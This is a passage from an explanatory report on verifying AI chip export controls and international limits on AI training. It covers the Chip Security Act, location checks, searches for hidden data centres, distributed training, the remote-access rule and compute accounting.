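- pings from a trusted landmark server
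- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves

To use the second option, a company must show that it has continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia might qualify, but a Singaporean company such as Megaspeed would not. Audits and pings correspond to the two methods that passed CSET's test. CSET did not review certification by the company itself, which depends on the company being honest and competent.

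The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, quotes the main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible at enactment. The department would decide which of those techniques to use.

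Rehman objects that "periodic" audits do not have to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, as the alleged Super Micro conspirators did with their replicas. The 95% figure for a sample of 300 assumes that the owner can neither predict which chips the inspector will choose nor borrow replacements in time. The department could fix this in its regulations, since "periodic" audits can still be held on random dates.

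Rehman also thinks one year is too long and notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines. But Avellar and Grunewald estimate that introducing a basic timing check would take about a year. A much shorter deadline might push the department towards audits and certificates, which need no new software.

Other versions differ in small but important ways. An August 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification", while the March 2026 text calls for evidence of diversion, which may include more than a location. In June 2026, Representative Huizenga (2026) of Michigan offered a version that would require the Commerce Department to begin studying further mechanisms on the day the act becomes law. The study would cover chips illegally "diverted or accessed", which might include remote use.

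### Its place in the defence bill

Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's version would include the act and two related bills. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

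On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the combined text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law in early December. Faisal says the version under negotiation would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so pings might still be only one option.

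The other two bills would cover some of what the Chip Security Act leaves out. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

Late changes are possible. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure called the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. But if the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026 with the March deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

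Even then, the act would do little about chips that smugglers have already taken to China, and nothing about the chips Huawei makes there. It is an export law, so it would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. An international agreement to limit training would have to cover all of these chips.

### Whether the checks would work at scale

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)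 reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster backs the bill and was recalling a private conversation, but other evidence supports his account. Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies already use pings to check that stored data stays in a particular country. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a conservative case for the act, Dorsey (2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated the timing check on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia has also built its own location software.

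It is more accurate to criticise location checks as untested than as infeasible. Nobody has published results for hundreds of thousands of AI chips in ordinary data centres, and false alarms near the Chinese border could be common. A large trial would provide the missing evidence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in July 2025 the association and other industry bodies asked Congress for a full review of feasibility before it legislated. During that delay, companies would export more chips without any check. If pings perform badly, the act also lets the Commerce Department use audits, which need no new technology.

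The industry is divided. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from companies that back the bill. One of them, GeoComply, said better location verification would help American security and industry. GeoComply works in location checking, so it could gain business from the law, just as chip sellers could lose some.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping can't be used to distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to check customers as well. Location checks are still worth doing, because a chip's presence in Shenzhen would break the rules whoever was using it.

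The same article says that tracking chips in real time would require vast infrastructure. That seems too pessimistic for pings, which Brass and Aarne estimate need only several dozen landmark servers. The act's options, periodic checks or pings, also don't require following a chip continuously.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Some customers worry that a chip that reports its location could also give the American government a backdoor, which is a hidden way into the device, or a kill switch, which disables it remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

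Transformer points out that a timing check needs no backdoor or kill switch, and that the act requires neither. The chip only has to sign a random number, which reveals nothing about the customer's data or models. Supporters add that the act bars kill switches. Such a ban would reassure foreign customers, but it could rule out expiring operating licences, one of the few proposed ways to deal with smuggled chips that never go online.

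Critics also compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a backdoor that let law enforcement read encrypted messages. Security experts warned that the backdoor would weaken encryption for everyone. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check does not let anyone decrypt anything. A check does add firmware, which can contain flaws, but these would be accidental, unlike the Clipper Chip's backdoor.

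The group also says the act would not create a surveillance system. Companies would hold the location data, with no live feed to the government, and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

This answer is less reassuring now that Nvidia plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The software will supply information for Bureau of Industry and Security audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A cloud company in Jakarta may not care much whether its location data goes to an American agency directly or through an American supplier.

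China objects to the controls themselves as well as to the technology. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when they moved towards the defence package in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would have reason to oppose effective location checks even if the checks were secure, because they would make it harder for Chinese buyers to get restricted chips. Some of its security concerns may still be sincere, since American officials would probably be suspicious too if China required its chips in American data centres to report their locations.

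### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

The direct cost of a ping network, $12.5 million a year, works out to $12.50 per chip if spread over a million chips, or about 0.04% of the price of an H100. Companies would also have to update firmware and answer investigators, but the industry is more worried about losing customers. Transformer says backdoors and tracking are the same problem for Nvidia, because either could make foreign buyers trust its chips less. The Semiconductor Industry Association also warns that rushed and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips.

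The number of lost sales would depend on what else customers could buy. FDD Action (2026), another group that supports the bill, quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for the H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. A buyer in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates who disliked location checks might struggle to find enough good chips elsewhere.

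That argument is weaker in China, where Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power. But Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue there, according to Faisal, although it still earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Location checks pose the greatest risk to sales in third countries, and those sales could shrink over time if Huawei or another foreign company began exporting good enough chips.

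Supporters also argue that location checks could increase sales. An official deciding whether to license 50,000 chips for a buyer in Southeast Asia may refuse if nobody can tell where the chips go afterwards. With regular checks, the official might approve the order, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the United States would allow more exports for this reason. The act does not promise exporters a licence in return, so any increase in sales would depend on how the administration used the information.

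Nvidia has publicly moved closer to the bill's supporters. On the day Scott gave his approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. Nvidia is now imposing a form of location check on some foreign customers, which makes it harder to argue that such checks would drive buyers away. A legal requirement would at least apply to its American competitors too.

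## Finding data centres that nobody declared

Location checks cannot find smuggled chips that stay offline, or Huawei chips that are on no American registry. To find them, an overseer has to look for what a large cluster needs, such as a building, a lot of electricity and staff.

Searching for undeclared data centres is more useful for enforcing an agreement to limit training than for export control. Under such an agreement, any undeclared cluster above the limit would be a violation. But a new data centre in China does not in itself break American rules, and overhead photographs do not show whether the chips inside were made by Huawei or smuggled in.

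### How much electricity a hidden site needs

Two published figures give the power needed per H100e. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 MW for 200,000 H100s and H200s. The two chips have the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100e:

300 MW ÷ 200,000 = 1.5 kW per H100e

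The other figure covers the whole world. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, which would draw over 10 GW:

10 GW ÷ 15 million ≈ 0.67 kW per H100e

The 0.67 kW figure is less than half the Colossus figure because it covers only the chips, not the servers, network and cooling. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for these, which gives about 1.7 kW, so the two figures roughly agree.

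The table uses a figure of 1.5 kW. The household and cost columns also scale down from Colossus, which used as much power as 250,000 households and had about $7 billion of hardware.

| Site (H100e) | Power for the whole site | Households with the same use | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 125 | $3.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,250 | $35 million |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 12,500 | $350 million |
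| 100,000 | 150 MW | 125,000 | $3.5 billion |

Other estimates are slightly lower. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each, and Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kW each.

Newer chips also do more work per watt. Pilz and colleagues find that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continued, a site in 2030 could match a 15 MW cluster from 2025 with about 3.5 MW. A hidden project that relied on old smuggled chips would not benefit.

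### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a large data centre from above. The main halls are big and usually have flat, pale roofs. Nearby may be an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large circular fans. A building of similar size with only loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These features are visible in images with a resolution of 50 cm or better.

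Governments and private researchers can buy such images without permission from the country they are looking at. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one set of images covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. Searchers with less money would have to start with likely places, such as the areas around large power lines.

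Images taken months apart can show a site under construction. The federation compared company announcements with images of Colossus and of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and found that the two did not always match. But the federation looked mainly at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, or roughly 33,000 to 67,000 H100e. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings and have no recognisable features.

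Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find much smaller sites, down to about 10 MW. They rely on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The test apparently included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest size the program can detect could be anywhere in that range.

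Larger data centres are easier to find mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, and the towers on smaller buildings tend to be compact rooftop units. A group of tall towers on the ground beside a small building would therefore look unusual.

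A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building. The flights also need access to the country's airspace, which a state hiding a data centre can refuse.

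Heat might reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, considered infrared images particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. But Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that each thermal pixel from Landsat-8, a public satellite, covers 100 by 100 metres. A building of 2,000 square metres would fill only a fifth of one pixel. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 metres and might pick out the building, but a warm roof could also belong to a factory.

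Teague and colleagues conclude that thermal satellites would probably miss a data centre on the seabed once it was running. They still think a state is unlikely to build one there, because technicians could hardly reach the chips for repairs and satellites could detect the construction work. They expect a cheating state to prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

Public searches have located only a small share of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that hold about 15% of the 20.2 million H100e produced. Most of the rest are probably not hidden, since the project looked only for large sites. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing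 power.

### Electricity records

Data centres use almost as much electricity at night as during the day, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company could therefore search its records for customers with a large, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this method works less well for smaller sites.

An electricity company would certainly notice a customer drawing 10 MW, but it might not know what the electricity was for. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at 335 to 1,325, which is probably too low.

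An undeclared data centre drawing 1 MW would resemble a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse in its electricity use, while one drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

National electricity statistics are even less help. On the assumptions used earlier for training runs, an H100e performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The electricity for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is then:

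10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × 1.5 kW ≈ 104 GWh

Epoch AI's figures imply that New York City uses that much electricity in about 21 hours. Spread over ten months, it would be too small to notice in the national statistics of any large country, so investigators would need records for individual customers.

Getting those records requires the electricity company's cooperation, which is realistic when a government is searching its own country for an undeclared private data centre. It is much less realistic when the government itself is the suspect, because it can order the company to withhold or alter the records. A site that runs entirely on its own generators would not appear in them.

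Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. The two methods support each other best against a private company, since a state could interfere with both.

### Suppliers, customs and banks

A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents to look for hidden sites. For example, investigators could ask makers of large chillers and transformers for their customers' addresses, then check whether each address belongs to a declared data centre or to another business that needs the equipment.

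Tracing sales of cooling equipment should work best for data centres above roughly 10 MW, because the equipment they use is unusual. A customer who buys one air-cooled chiller could be running a hotel. Investigators also need the suppliers to cooperate, which is easier to arrange if the suppliers are in a different country from the suspect.

Customs data can reveal imports that the declared data centres do not explain. If a country declares 50,000 new chips but imports enough servers for 80,000, investigators can ask where the other 30,000 went. Wasil and colleagues point out that a country could avoid this check by using older chips or making new ones domestically.

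Banks could report unusual purchases, just as they already report suspected money laundering. At Colossus's prices, the hardware for 1,000 H100e costs about $35 million, which is a lot for a newly founded company with no obvious customers. A buyer could spread the payments over several shell companies, so investigators would have to compare bank reports with customs data. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring as well. If a state pays from a secret budget, the banks may have nothing to report.

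Chips could also be hidden inside a data centre that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors check a building's design and visit it during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

### People who know about the project

Baker and colleagues consider satellite images, supplier records and financial audits only supplementary, because a determined cheat can get around each of them. They put more weight on informants, because someone has to build the site, install the chips and write the training code, and any of these people could report it to a foreign government.

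A large cluster also needs regular repairs. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Some common faults, such as a dirty or loose optical cable, need a technician on site.

There are few enough leading AI researchers for inspectors to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. If thirty of them left their jobs in the same month and stopped publishing, inspectors could check whether they had joined an undeclared project.

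After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped nuclear scientists find peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues suggest that similar incentives could help AI researchers who lose their jobs because of an agreement.

Their draft also offers whistleblowers anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards might be hard to include in a treaty, since some governments would see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

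Staff at a secret site may have no safe way to contact anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular in-person interviews, so that everyone has a chance to speak and nobody has to reveal that they asked to. These interviews need the cooperation of the state, which could threaten staff beforehand. Whistleblowers can still act without a formal programme, but it is harder.

What matters for these methods is how many people know about the project, not how large the building is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

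- 500 people: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%
- 50 people: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on the publicly listed team for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably left out construction workers and maintenance staff. A secret project would try to use fewer people and choose loyal ones, so the real chance per person could be much lower than 0.5%.

AI systems may also replace many of the researchers. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A project that needed only technicians and a few managers would have far fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would also know about the violation.

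### Challenge inspections

All these methods produce suspicions that someone has to confirm. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a state that suspects a hidden site can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the council approves, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, other parties can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

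The time limit should make it hard to hide a large cluster. At eight chips per server, a site with 10,000 H100s would have to get 1,250 servers past a checkpoint in one day. Deleting the data would be much easier, so inspectors might find the chips without learning what they had computed. Under an agreement that requires every large cluster to be declared, finding the chips would be enough to prove a violation.

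The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, although the council can change the limit. If a country had 300 customers whose steady electricity use might indicate a 10 MW data centre, inspecting them all would take 15 years. For 1 MW data centres, there could be thousands of such customers. Inspectors would therefore need good evidence before choosing a site.

The approval rule could be a greater weakness. The council must approve an inspection by consensus, so a suspected state with a seat on it might be able to block the inspection. The two sides must also agree on the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state no right to refuse. But Scher notes that no party to the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the convention offers little evidence of how well such inspections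 work against a cheating state.

Nuclear inspections have more of a track record. Member states have given the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite images and documents about undeclared activities in Iran, and their intelligence led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea. But finding a hidden site is useful only if other governments are prepared to respond. North Korea later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme.

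### What size of site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e or more are mostly detectable if their owners don't try to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder, and at 100 H100e no physical method they examined can distinguish a site from an ordinary business.

Data centres are harder to find when their operators deliberately conceal them. Researchers think a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 equivalents would still be difficult to hide, but they could not confidently rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a site could be no larger than roughly one million H100 equivalents, the amount that may remain unaccounted for.

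Undeclared data centres could be easier or harder to find than these conclusions suggest. The 10,000 figure relies on one public analysis with only four small data centres in its sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have not studied concealment enough. Seismic or acoustic sensors might help detect an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspicious site than for searching a country.

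Scher considers clusters equivalent to about 8 H100 chips effectively undetectable. These are far too small to train a frontier model, but he cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more computing power than that to develop. Searching for buildings would therefore do little to stop small-scale research.

### Splitting a training run across many sites

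A cheat may not need a large building if it can train one model across ten sites of 1,000 H100e each. Each site would use only 1.5 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips have to communicate constantly. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. In each step, a group calculates a gradient, a list of small changes that should improve the model. The groups then average their gradients and update their copies before starting the next step. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so each chip in a group holds only part of it, and the connections within a group need to be even faster.

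In an invented example, a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each entry in the gradient takes 2 bytes, so the gradient is 2 terabytes. A connection between two sites that carries 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds to send it. If the chips take 20 seconds to compute each step and then wait for the transfer, they work for only 20 of every 180 seconds, or 11% of the time.

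Newer methods let each site take many steps on its own before sharing its results. If the sites in the example synchronise every 100 steps, they compute for 2,000 seconds and then communicate for 160 seconds, so the chips work 93% of the time.

Training still loses some efficiency because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Each site trains its copy on different data, and averaging the copies may lose some of what they learned. The project may therefore need more computation to produce an equally good model.

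Developers already train across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Gemini Ultra, which Google trained in multiple data centres. Outside estimates suggest that Google used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 in total. But Google has very fast connections between its data centres, and the groups synchronised in the ordinary way. Gemini therefore shows that a large run can span several sites, but not that it can do so over slow connections. The evidence Scher and Thiergart give for less frequent synchronisation comes from much smaller runs.

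If a training run split across 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each cost 30% more than a run at one site, a state could easily afford it. The 30% is only illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. A single site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 289 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten sites with 1,000 each would need about 376 days if splitting the run required 30% more computation, and 579 days if it required twice as much. A patient state might accept either delay.

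Commercial developers also have reasons to improve distributed training. If current trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will need about 9 GW, and Pilz and colleagues expect companies to consider spreading training runs over several locations because a single site may not have enough power. A cheat could then copy methods companies developed for lawful use. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits some forms of distributed training, and Scher suggests that an agreement might also ban research on it. A ban would not remove methods that researchers have already published.

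Splitting a run also has disadvantages for the cheat, because more sites usually need more staff and suppliers, and the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and chip tracking could still work against relatively small clusters. They expect even a network of thousands of ordinary consumer devices to involve many accomplices, any of whom could report it.

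### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips is more promising than searching for data centres, mainly because of distributed training. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, each using about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

They also argue that data centres are too broad a target. According to the 2024 figures they cite, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. A rule that opened every medium-sized data centre to inspectors would cover many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Governments would probably resist such inspections, and inspectors would waste much of their time.

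Fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips. Small hidden data centres are much harder to find than large ones, but the chips that go into them are just as easy to count at the factory.

This argument is convincing for chips not yet made. It is weaker for the millions already in use, whose records are incomplete, and for chips from a factory whose government helps it underreport production. In those cases, searching for data centres could reveal chips missing from the records.

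The two methods also work best at different scales. A global count could easily miss a site of 10,000 H100e because of errors, but the site is large enough that satellites would have a good chance of finding it if its owner has not disguised it. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 1,000, which only good chip records or an informant would be likely to reveal.

Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both, with more emphasis on chips. This seems right for an agreement between rival states, especially because satellite monitoring needs no permission and can begin before the agreement does. Governments could start by recording new large industrial buildings and their cooling and power equipment. If a state later denied that a building was a data centre, inspectors could check images taken during construction, before the roof was on.

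## Checking what declared chips are used for

A chip can pass every location check and still be used to break the rules. A Chinese company that could not legally buy the chip may be using it remotely while it stays in its approved data centre in Malaysia. Under an international agreement, a developer could train a forbidden model on chips in a declared cluster.

### Renting chips abroad

For years, American rules let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover computing capacity sold over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by Wiley, a Washington law firm. A Thai data centre could therefore serve a Chinese customer with chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

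This became a political issue in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones in tests. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and accessing them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc reports that the bureau's enforcement staff then began listing the countries where Chinese firms rent chips, although it was unclear whether the bureau had any power over cloud services.

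A new rule avoids that problem by controlling the chips instead of the service. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are on the embargo list, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

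If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips arrive, its owner or operator may also need a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or face restrictions on future exports.

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

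### How much a Chinese company can still rent

The rule counts computing power as "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

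1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit is strict for a single data centre. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of fifteen unrelated companies and have 10,500. The rule adds data centres together only if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It isn't obvious whether the fifteen companies' data centres become linked when one customer trains a model across all of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry comment on how the bureau adds up computing power. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

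Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are also exempt. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for this purpose and train a language model on them every night. Over 100 days of half-time use, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips would be in the right place and the data centre would know its customer, but the retailer would be using the chips for work it had not declared.

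The bureau relies on data centres and chip sellers to enforce the rule by investigating their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. That should catch a well-known company renting under its own name. It would work less well against a shell company that declares a false owner, or a customer who lies about what the chips are used for.

### Compute accounting step by step

Compute accounting is a way to check the work itself. Nobody has yet used it to enforce an agreement, and the proposals differ in detail, but the basic procedure is:

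1. The operator of a cluster records every task, including the model, the data, the chips and the time taken.
2. The operator computes a hash of each record and sends the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator puts the matching records into a secure computer, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculations.
5. The inspectors add up how long all the declared tasks should have taken and compare the total with the time the chips had available.

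A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the file. The inspectors therefore learn almost nothing from the hashes alone. Cryptographers call sending a hash a commitment, because if the operator later changes the record, it will no longer match the hash.

Rerunning randomly chosen tasks from the records exposes false entries, such as a secret training run that the operator declared as customer service. Tasks that were never recorded can be found by adding up the time the recorded tasks took.

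### How much a random sample would miss

A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors repeat one chip-hour in every 100,000, they repeat 240. An operator who covers a secret training run with false records gets away with it only if none of the false hours is in the sample:

chance of escaping = (1 − 1/100,000)^(hidden chip-hours)

| Hidden chip-hours | Training compute | Chance of escaping |
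|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 74% |
| 300,000 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 5% |
| 700,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1% |

The last row is the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow. Inspectors could almost certainly catch a secret run of that size by checking a sample small enough for ten H100s to repeat in a day. If they checked ten times as many hours, every hidden amount in the table would fall by a factor of ten.

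These figures assume that the secure computer always recognises a false record. They also assume that every chip-hour has a record, which is harder to ensure.

Suppose the chips in this cluster could average 40% of their peak speed, but the declared tasks account for only 35%. The operator blames a slow network. The missing five percentage points are an eighth of the useful work the cluster could do, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times as much as the operator could hide by falsifying records with a 5% chance of escaping detection. Inspectors could repeat some tasks on the same type of hardware to see how fast they should run. But real clusters also lose time to repairs, and a chatbot service may have many idle chips at night.

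*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for MIRI, describes a way to check idle chips by filling their memory. Inspectors load random data into a machine until it has no room for a hidden model, then ask for randomly chosen pieces and time the answers. A machine takes about 0.1 microseconds to read its own working memory, while fetching the data from another machine adds one or two microseconds.

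Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's in this way.

### Checks inside the chip

Someone has to check that the operator's records match what the chips did, and one option is to build checks into the chips. A chip could count its operations (metering), sign a statement about the software it is running (attestation), or work only with a current permit (licensing).

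Most of these ideas date from 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, which inspectors could later match to a declared training run. In 2024, CNAS proposed a security module and renewable operating licences.

Since then, companies have made the most progress on attestation, which Nvidia's newest chips support. The power readings from Fleet Intelligence also show roughly how busy each chip is, but not what it is computing. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Metering and licensing on behalf of an outside overseer are still mostly designs. A 2025 design would add a small component to the chip's memory to monitor the data passing through it.

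These mechanisms are attractive for export control because they could work in countries that American inspectors cannot visit. An exporter could, for example, license a chip for 10²¹ FLOP, enough for about a month of normal work, and renew the licence only if the customer still qualified.

However, metering alone would not show what the chips were used for. A count of 10²¹ FLOP could come from training a model or from using one to answer questions. The count also doesn't show whether 1,000 chips were used for one large model or 1,000 small ones.

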